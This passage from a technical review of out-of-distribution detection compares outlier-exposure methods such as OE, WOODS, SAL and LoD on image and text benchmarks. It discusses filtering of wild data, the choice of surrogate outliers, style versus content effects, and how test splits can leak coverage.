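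The next table gives their 2024 results with CIFAR-100 as ID data and textures as outliers. The share of ID data among the kept inputs follows from the two error rates and π.

| π | Outliers discarded | ID inputs kept | ID share of kept inputs | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 37% | 3.1% | 48% | 5.77 |
| 0.1 | 30% | 3.7% | 32% | 5.73 |
| 0.2 | 22% | 4.5% | 19% | 5.71 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 4.7% | 6% | 5.64 |
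| 0.9 | 26% | 4.8% | 0.7% | 5.88 |

The share of discarded outliers falls and then rises, as Du and colleagues predicted. At π = 1, the filter discards 29% of them. But this hardly affects the detector. Its FPR95 is almost the same whether half of the supposed outliers are ID data or less than 1% are.

The filter makes fewer errors when the ID classes are easier to learn. At π = 0.1, it discarded 17% of outliers and kept 1.8% of ID inputs with CIFAR-10, compared with 30% and 3.7% with CIFAR-100.

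### SAL, WOODS and OE on the same wild data

In the main experiment, Du and colleagues used half of the CIFAR-100 training set (25,000 images) as labeled ID data and drew the ID part of the wild data from the other half, with π = 0.1. All the methods in this table trained on such a mixture.

| Method | House numbers | Places | Cropped scenes | Resized scenes | Textures | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
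| OE | 1.57 | 60.24 | 3.83 | 0.93 | 27.89 | 18.89 |
| WOODS | 0.12 | 29.58 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 9.12 | 7.80 |
| SAL | 0.07 | 3.53 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 5.73 | 1.88 |
| SAL with GradNorm filter | 1.08 | 62.07 | 0.51 | 5.16 | 50.39 | 23.84 |

Each column reports a separate experiment, and **the wild mixture always contained outliers from the dataset used in testing**. For example, the detector that missed 3.53% of Places photographs had trained on other Places photographs. The averages combine results from five such specialized detectors, so they don't measure how well a single detector handles unfamiliar kinds of outlier.

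Places accounts for 5.2 points of SAL's 5.9-point advantage over WOODS. On house numbers and both sets of scenes, WOODS was already close to perfect. SAL classified 73.71% of ID images correctly and WOODS 75.22%.

GradNorm, an older score, uses the length of a gradient instead of its projection onto v, and it takes that gradient from a different loss, the divergence between the prediction and the uniform distribution. This comparison therefore doesn't show whether the projection or the loss made the difference. OE without any filter had a lower average than filtering with GradNorm, so a poor filter can be worse than none. Replacing the predicted classes in SAL with random ones was worse still, at 57.39.

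### Is filtering needed at all?

In theory, filtering the wild data does not help. The mixture identity implies that an ideal learner that separates ID data from all the wild data already ranks inputs correctly. A filter can only remove information that this learner would have used.

A good filter strengthens the signal. In the five-cell example with π = 0.1, training on all the wild data gives ideal scores of 0.53 in A and B and 0.42 in C. If a filter keeps exactly the inputs in C and D, the scores become 1 in A and B and 0.12 in C. A network can learn this larger difference from far fewer examples. But if the filter keeps only D, the score in C is also 1, so the detector treats the outliers there like typical ID data, and more wild data wouldn't correct this.

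SAL's filter seems to help even though it isn't very accurate. When Du and colleagues used the filtering score itself as the detector, the average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 33.58%. Training a detector on the inputs the filter kept lowered it to 1.88%. The rough selection was evidently enough for the detector to learn what the outliers had in common.

The three-way comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering, because OE, WOODS and SAL also use different losses. A better indication comes from varying π. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LoD*, reran the earlier methods from their published code on four harder benchmarks. In one of them, six CIFAR-10 classes are ID data and the other four are outliers. The wild data again contain the same kind of outlier as the test. These are the average FPR95 figures:

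| π | OE | Energy training | WOODS | SAL | LoD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36.69 | 44.86 | 37.86 | 19.18 | 13.41 |
| 0.5 | 25.95 | 24.70 | 28.42 | 19.16 | 12.94 |
| 0.9 | 20.09 | 16.32 | 25.58 | 19.39 | 12.59 |

When outliers are rare, SAL does much better than the methods that don't filter. But at π = 0.9, ordinary energy training on the unfiltered data does better than SAL. Energy training improves greatly as the share of outliers in the wild data grows, while SAL doesn't improve at all, perhaps because its filter keeps discarding real outliers. WOODS also loses its lead here, with a higher average than OE at every π.

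### Other ways to filter

Geng and colleagues' own method, LoD, trains a classifier with a background class and labels every wild input as background. In theory, training on this task makes filtering unnecessary, but LoD uses it to filter the wild data. The wild ID inputs have labels that conflict with those of the labeled ID data, so their loss stays higher than that of the outliers. LoD averages each wild input's loss over training, splits the averages into two groups with k-means, and trains a new detector on the low-loss group.

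Geng and colleagues argue that this happens because networks fit correct labels before they memorize wrong ones. They prove that the two groups have different average losses in a simplified model with a linear classifier, two Gaussian classes and random label errors. But in their experiments the results kept improving from 100 to 500 epochs, which is late for an effect of early training. The mixture identity gives a simpler explanation, since even the ideal classifier gives outliers a lower loss under this labeling.

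Clustering chooses a threshold automatically, but not necessarily a good one. In the five cells, the ideal losses are about 0.75 in A and B, 0.54 in C and 0 in D. The best division into two clusters puts D on its own, so the filter would miss every outlier in C.

*Medix* also uses gradients, but takes their median over the wild data for each weight. It then repeatedly removes the inputs whose removal brings these medians closest to the average ID gradient, and treats the removed inputs as outliers.

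Its theory covers an ideal version of the filter that knows exactly how many wild inputs are ID. Apart from terms for sampling and separation, the filter removes at most π/(1 − π) of the ID inputs and keeps at most (1 − π)/(2π) of the outliers. At π = 0.1 these limits are 11% and 450%. Both are below 100% only when π is between 1/3 and 1/2, and at π = 0.4 they are 67% and 75%. Any filter that keeps as many inputs as there are ID inputs satisfies the first limit, even one that chooses at random, because it removes one ID input for each outlier it keeps.

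On CIFAR-100 with π = 0.5, the median filter had an average FPR95 of 5.42, compared with 6.74 for WOODS. The main comparison leaves out SAL, which averaged 1.40 in Du and colleagues' tests with the same π and the same five kinds of outlier.

Du (2025), in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, applies the approach to false statements by language models. The unlabeled mixture is a model's own outputs, some truthful and some not. The method uses a subspace of the model's internal representations to estimate which outputs are truthful, then trains a classifier on those estimated labels.

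### Outliers that the wild data did not contain

Du and colleagues also ran a test with random web images as the wild outliers, CIFAR-10 as the ID data and π = 0.1. The table compares the average FPR95 over the same five kinds of test outlier in both situations.

| Method | Wild outliers of the tested kind | Wild outliers from random web images |
|---|---|---|
| OE | 7.38 | 17.92 |
| Energy training | 8.52 | 13.28 |
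| WOODS | 3.77 | 9.64 |
| SAL | 0.71 | 7.50 |

SAL still has the lowest average, but it misses about ten times as many outliers as before and loses most of its relative advantage over WOODS. The networks in the mismatched test trained for 50 epochs instead of 100, which may explain some of the decline. On cropped scenes, WOODS had a lower FPR95 than SAL, 1.31 compared with 2.73.

KNN+, which uses no outliers, averaged 10.30 on these five sets, better than OE and energy training with random web images and only slightly worse than WOODS. It also beat SAL on house numbers (2.99 versus 4.94) and textures (9.65 versus 11.60), though it had twice as many labeled ID images.

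Even a difference in image processing between the wild and test outliers can affect detection. In another test with CIFAR-100 as ID data, the wild outliers were cropped photographs from Tiny ImageNet and the test outliers were resized photographs from the same collection. SAL missed 43.11% of the test outliers. When the wild outliers were resized and the test outliers were cropped, it missed 19.30%.

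The median filter also did better than methods without a filter when the test outliers differed from the wild ones. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, random web images as the wild outliers and house numbers as the test outliers, its FPR95 was 41.29, while OE, energy training and WOODS were all between 68 and 70. The difference in AUROC was much smaller, 87.25 compared with 86.76 for WOODS. When the wild data contained house numbers, the filter missed 0.16% of them.

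The plant-disease tests in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* suggest how much worse detection gets when the training outliers are unlabeled. OE and energy training had 1,600 photographs labeled as outliers, while WOODS had the same photographs mixed with 1,505 unlabeled leaf images. The test outliers were cars, textures and flowers, which none of the methods had seen. The average FPR95 was 25.0 for energy training, 55.8 for OE and 76.7 for WOODS. A classifier trained without any outliers, with a separate yes-or-no output for each disease, averaged 77.0.

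## Experiments on how the choice of surrogate matters

An average FPR95 mixes outliers that resemble the surrogates with outliers that don't, so it is a poor measure of coverage. Separate results for each kind of outlier are more useful, and so are experiments that swap one surrogate set for another.

Hendrycks and colleagues concluded from their 2018 experiments that surrogates should be numerous, varied in content and mostly natural images. Bitterwolf and colleagues reached the same conclusion after training on several surrogate sets of their own.

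### Seven kinds of outlier, one surrogate set

Bitterwolf and colleagues trained their main detectors on nearly nine million OpenImages photographs, shrunk to CIFAR's size of 32 by 32 pixels. The table gives the FPR95 they reported in 2022 for OE and for a plain classifier.

| Test outliers | CIFAR-10, plain | CIFAR-10, OE | CIFAR-100, plain | CIFAR-100, OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 17.51 | 0.00 | 22.60 | 0.67 |
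| Smooth noise | 65.81 | 0.00 | 70.98 | 0.08 |
| Classrooms | 50.00 | 0.00 | 78.33 | 0.00 |
| Faces | 76.00 | 0.45 | – | – |
| House numbers | 47.87 | 9.58 | 75.50 | 47.36 |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 53.44 | 42.33 | 77.43 | 77.42 |
| The other CIFAR set | 60.43 | 54.05 | 80.55 | 84.64 |

(CIFAR-100 has classes for men and women, so faces are not outliers there.)

OE catches nearly all the noise, although hardly any photograph in OpenImages can look like noise, so a detector can evidently catch outliers that are very different from its surrogates. OE does worst on images from the other CIFAR set. For CIFAR-10, the miss rate falls only from the plain classifier's 60.43 to 54.05, and for CIFAR-100 it rises from 80.55 to 84.64. Over five training runs, OE averaged 54.35 and 83.47 on these images, with standard deviations below 1. The plain classifier was run only once, so the rise is weak evidence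 that OE does harm but good evidence that it didn't help.

A lack of relevant subjects among the surrogates is an unlikely explanation, since the nine million web photographs in OpenImages must include many of the animals, vehicles and everyday objects that the CIFAR sets show. But both CIFAR sets came from 80 Million Tiny Images, whereas Bitterwolf and colleagues made their surrogates by shrinking OpenImages photographs. A network can therefore tell ID data from surrogates partly by style, meaning the traces of how a dataset's makers collected and processed its images. Because the CIFAR sets share a source, a CIFAR-100 image looks like a CIFAR-10 image when judged by style.

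Their binary discriminator fits this account, because its score estimates only the density ratio between ID data and surrogates. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, it had an AUROC of 99.93% on new OpenImages photographs but 47.82% on CIFAR-10 images, slightly worse than guessing. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, it missed 77.50% of CIFAR-100 images, far more than the plain classifier did. OE's score also depends on how clearly an input belongs to one class, which may be why it is less affected.

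In an extreme case of the problem, the surrogates and the ID images had been resized with different methods. The discriminator then classified every training image correctly, but neither it nor OE generalized to the test outliers.

### Swapping the surrogates

Bitterwolf and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other surrogate sets. One was 80 Million Tiny Images, which matches CIFAR in style. The other was a narrow set of house-number images, far from CIFAR in both style and subject. The next table shows the FPR95 of OE with CIFAR-10 as ID data.

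| Test outliers | Plain classifier | OpenImages surrogates | Tiny Images surrogates | House-number surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 75.69 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 92.01 |
| Smooth noise | 62.58 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 41.27 |
| Classrooms | 52.67 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 54.33 |
| Faces | 83.79 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 76.51 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.91 | 54.05 | 26.12 | 60.55 |
| House numbers | 48.33 | 9.58 | 1.96 | 0.03 |
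| OpenImages | 66.38 | 3.46 | 27.07 | 65.52 |
| Tiny Images | 60.53 | 42.33 | 5.96 | 55.91 |

Switching from OpenImages to Tiny Images halves the miss rate on CIFAR-100 images. The two runs differ in more than the surrogates, however. For Tiny Images, Bitterwolf and colleagues took the OE network that its inventors had published, and they left out a form of image augmentation that they used with OpenImages. (The plain classifier in this table also trained without it, which is why its figures differ from those in the earlier table.)

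Neither difference is likely to explain the result. The plain classifier misses about the same share of CIFAR-100 images with the augmentation (60.43%) as without it (62.91%). They also trained their own classifiers with a background class in both series, and these improved just as much, from 55.16 to 24.13 when scored by their largest class probability. The discriminator improved even more, from 77.50 to 24.70.

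With CIFAR-100 as ID data, the same switch raised the discriminator's AUROC on CIFAR-10 images from 47.82% to 76.56%. The discriminator could no longer rely on style, so it had to learn something about content. But OE with Tiny Images still missed 79.77% of the CIFAR-10 images, hardly better than the plain classifier's 81.97%. Choosing the hardest surrogates, as ATOM does, didn't help either. ATOM without its perturbations missed 90.58%, though with a different architecture.

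OE even missed 45.59% of new Tiny Images, which come from the surrogate distribution itself, so poor coverage can't explain these misses. One possible cause is overlap with the ID data. Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the CIFAR images from the collection, but other pictures of the same 100 classes presumably remained, and accepting one of those counts as a miss. The CIFAR-10 test images have a similar problem, since CIFAR-10 has a truck class and CIFAR-100 has a pickup truck class.

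When trained on house numbers, a very narrow set of surrogates, OE caught 99.97% of new house numbers but missed an average of 63.73% across the other seven kinds of outlier, compared with 66.36% for the plain classifier. It improved on smooth noise but got worse on uniform noise. The discriminator missed no house numbers but missed an average of 72.95% of the other outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute this to the ease of the task, which a network can solve using features specific to house numbers. Combining the discriminator with class probabilities lowered its average miss rate to 46.27%, so the classifier's confidence made up for some of what the surrogates lacked.

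A further experiment removes the difference in style between ID data and surrogates by taking both from ImageNet. The ID data were its animal pictures, grouped into nine classes, and the surrogates were its remaining classes. OE lowered the miss rate from 73.20% to 0.04% on cars and from 50.23% to 0.18% on aircraft, but only from 60.11% to 21.06% on flowers. The smaller improvement on flowers is expected if coverage matters, because ImageNet has many vehicle classes but only a few flower classes. However, the test images of flowers, cars and aircraft came from other datasets, so style could still have helped the detector.

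### Style or content?

A detector that relies on style wrongly accepts unknown objects photographed like the ID data and wrongly rejects known objects photographed differently. Ordinary benchmarks penalize only the first error, because they label every image from another dataset as an outlier.

In semantically coherent detection, an image counts as ID or OOD based on its subject, not the dataset it comes from. Peng and colleagues use such a benchmark, with CIFAR-10 as the labeled ID data and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small ImageNet pictures, as the unlabeled pool. Some pictures in the pool belong to CIFAR-10's classes. The test images come from six datasets, and a truck from any of them counts as ID.

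OE with surrogate outliers does slightly worse than a plain classifier on this benchmark. Its average FPR95 is 50.53%, against 46.03% for the classifier, and its AUROC is 88.93%, against 92.89%. Peng and colleagues argue that OE fits low-level differences between the datasets rather than differences in their subjects.

Contamination could produce the same result, because OE treats the entire pool as outliers. It trains the model to make low-confidence predictions on the pool's truck images, but the test counts such images as in-distribution. The benchmark changes the labels and the test together, so it can't separate this effect from reliance on style.

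Peng and colleagues' method first cleans the pool and then trains a new network on the result, which lowers FPR95 to 13.06. Without the uniformity loss on outliers in that last stage, FPR95 rises to 29.01. Surrogates from another dataset were therefore very useful once the ID classes had been removed from the pool, which is evidence against a pessimistic reading of OE's result.

Another of their experiments changes only which images from the pool serve as outliers. An image qualifies if its score is below a chosen quantile of the labeled ID images' scores. At a quantile of 0, it must look less like ID data than every labeled image. The average FPR95 was as follows:

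| Quantile | 0 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR95 | 49.07 | 34.88 | 23.93 | 19.34 | 13.69 | 13.06 |

Extreme outliers alone were nearly useless, and adding closer ones cut the miss rate by almost three quarters. A higher quantile also admits more images, so closeness may not explain all of the improvement. Tiny ImageNet is both the source of the pool and one of the six test sets, which makes the average look better than it would on new sources.

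### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes the more basic objection that asking whether an input has an uncertain label or unusual features differs from asking whether it comes from another distribution. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns whatever features distinguish the two. An airplane may happen to have the features of one of them, and the network will then be confident. That confidence correctly reflects which class the airplane's features match, but it doesn't indicate whether the airplane comes from the training distribution.

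The paper extends this objection to OE because the network still has only ID classes as outputs. The argument is weaker for OE, whose ideal output depends on the probability that an input is ID rather than a surrogate. The network is therefore trained to distinguish ID inputs from outliers, but only outliers from P_aux. OE's remaining defect is that it also gives lower scores to ID inputs whose class is unclear.

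The paper's experiment used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with small ImageNet pictures as surrogates. The failure on handwritten digits mentioned earlier can't be due only to how different digits look from natural images, since noise looks even less natural and Bitterwolf and colleagues found that OE detected all of it.

OE also made the classifier less accurate on known classes in unfamiliar conditions. Accuracy fell by more than 10% across three shifted versions of the CIFAR-10 task. Part of the loss may again come from style. Two of the three test sets, STL-10 and CINIC-10, contain ImageNet pictures, and training on the surrogates had lowered the network's confidence on such pictures. But accuracy also fell on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where this explanation doesn't apply.

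The paper also reports lower accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, but other experiments found little or no loss. With OpenImages surrogates, OE's accuracy was 95.06%, compared with 95.16% for a plain classifier, and the OE network trained on Tiny Images was almost one percentage point more accurate than its plain counterpart. Neither comparison included shifted inputs, so they don't address the more serious concern that OE lowers accuracy on such inputs. An operator who needs a classifier to work with a new camera should test its accuracy on shifted images before using OE.

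According to the paper, adding an outlier class seems the most natural remedy, provided that its examples represent the outliers the system will meet. In a small test, a network was trained with keyboards and porcupines as ID classes and with cups and skyscrapers as the outlier class. It recognized bottles and cans as outliers but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups. The paper concludes that an outlier class works only for outliers like those in training, and suggests that builders usually can't supply representative examples. This result is unsurprising for a surrogate set of two classes, and it doesn't show what thousands of classes would achieve.

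The same paper estimates how much error would remain with perfect coverage. It fixes a network's features and trains a linear classifier to separate ID data from examples of the actual test outliers. With ImageNet as ID data and other ImageNet-like classes as outliers, the AUROC was more than 5 points below 100%, even with features from a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data. A nonlinear classifier might do better on the same features, and training on outliers can change the features themselves, so the paper overstates the result when it calls this error irreducible. Still, the result indicates that good surrogates would not be enough to eliminate this error when only the last layer can be trained.

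It also shows why a detector tuned to one kind of outlier may fail on another. A distance score improved by more than 10 points of AUROC on average when it used only the feature directions that best separated in-distribution data from the outliers being tested. Directions chosen for one outlier set made detection worse on others. Without examples of the outliers a detector will face, its builder can't know which directions to keep.

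### The same surrogates with different methods

The plant-disease study *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* compares methods using the same surrogates. The ID data are photographs of apple leaves, and the surrogates come from ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen because ImageNet classifiers confidently mislabel them. The table shows the percentage of outliers each method missed on each test set.

| Method | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
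|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 100.0 | 94.2 | 100.0 |
| Separate yes-or-no outputs, no outliers | 90.4 | 66.0 | 74.5 |
| OE | 55.1 | 27.6 | 84.7 |
| Energy training | 30.6 | 23.1 | 21.2 |
| WOODS | 85.8 | 59.7 | 84.7 |
| Outlier class | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The outlier class works almost perfectly on three datasets that were not used in training, yet it fails on hamsters. The two tests differ in how closely the outliers resemble the inliers. The leaf photographs all have much in common, so a network can reject a car, or even a flower, by learning what apple leaves look like. Hamsters and porcupines, however, are both small animals from the same collection of tiny pictures.

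OE, energy training and the network with an outlier class all used the same labeled outliers, so coverage can't explain the differences between them, but the training procedure might. The network with the outlier class started from ImageNet weights, while the other two fine-tuned an existing leaf classifier, and OE did so at a much lower learning rate. WOODS needed several adjustments before it trained stably, including a cap on its penalty weights and a false-alarm limit of 10% instead of 5%.

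OE missed more flowers than a classifier that was trained without outliers but had separate outputs for each disease. However, OE had the higher AUROC, 82.6% compared with 79.4%. Because the ranking depends on the metric, the table is poor evidence that OE's surrogates did harm.

For most methods, cars were about as hard to detect as flowers, although flowers look much more like leaves to a person. The usual division into near and far outliers relies on human judgment, and a network's features may order the same datasets differently. In the plain classifier, the distance from a test image to its five nearest training images already separated flowers from leaves with an AUROC of 81%. Energy training raised this to 98%. Much of the needed information was therefore present before training on any surrogate, probably because of pretraining on ImageNet, but the plain classifier's confidence did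 not reflect it.

### More surrogates from one source

*AP-OOD* (2026) varies the number of surrogates while keeping their source fixed. The ID data are BBC news articles given to a summarization model, and the surrogates are up to 10,000 passages of general web text. The test outliers are articles from other news outlets, Reddit posts and casual dialogues.

The method scores a text by a squared distance d² computed from the model's internal vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word). Training treats exp(−d²) as the probability that the text is ID, so it lowers the distance toward zero for ID texts and raises it for surrogates. A text with d² = 0.1 has a probability of about 90%, and one with d² = 3 has about 5%.

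Detection improved as the number of surrogates grew, and for every number of surrogates, the method had the highest AUROC of the four tested. Every surrogate came from the same web corpus, so the experiment tests the effect of their number but not of the choice of corpus. The paper warns that surrogates determine the shape of the boundary, which may be wrong for the task if the surrogates differ from the outliers that occur in use.

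Surrogates could also improve the results only slightly, because the method already had an average AUROC of 98.91% and an average FPR95 of 4.67 without them. An older distance score, which averages a text's token vectors first, had an average FPR95 of 39.69. Averaging can erase the difference between ID texts and outliers. In the paper's toy example, each ID text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each outlier has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Every text averages to about (0, 0), so no number of surrogates could help a detector that uses only the averages.

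### How a test can leak coverage

Requiring that the training and test sets share no images doesn't control how similar their outliers are. Suppose a builder has ten kinds of outlier, with 100 images of each. If the builder shuffles all 1,000 images and holds out a fifth for testing, about 80 images of each kind remain for training, so the surrogates include every kind in the test. If the builder holds out two whole kinds instead, 800 images still remain for training, but none are of the kinds in the test. A detector that memorizes the look of each training kind could catch every outlier in the first test and none in the second.

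Both tests are legitimate, but only the second estimates performance on unfamiliar outliers. The gap can be large. In results from Bitterwolf and colleagues, with CIFAR-10 as ID data, OE missed 3.46% of new OpenImages photographs after training on OpenImages, 27.07% after training on Tiny Images and 65.52% after training on images of house numbers. Randomly splitting one pool of OpenImages photographs into training and test sets would have given only the 3.46% figure.

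Choosing surrogates and test outliers with different subjects may not be enough to separate them. CIFAR-100 shares no images with the Tiny Images surrogates, but both come from the same collection, which improves OE's result of 26.12 on CIFAR-100. The result of 54.05 with OpenImages is the better guide to performance on near outliers when the surrogates come from a different source, but it would be too pessimistic for a builder who can collect surrogates from the same source as the future outliers.

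Pretraining can also expose a detector to the kinds of outliers it is tested on, even if it never trains on labeled outliers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* compares 54 image classifiers on outliers taken from ImageNet-21K, the larger version of ImageNet. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which had already seen such pictures with labels, detected these outliers much better than other networks with about the same ID accuracy. The leaf classifier in the plant-disease study also started from ImageNet weights, so its pretraining had already included cars and some flowers.

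One difficulty with holding out whole groups is that there are usually few of them. Across the seven test sets for CIFAR-10, OE's miss rate with OpenImages surrogates ranges from 0% to 54.05%, with a mean of 15.20% and a standard deviation of about 23 points. If those seven sets were a random sample of all the kinds of outlier a system might encounter, the mean would have a standard error of almost 9 points. Testing on more images of the same seven kinds would barely reduce that error.
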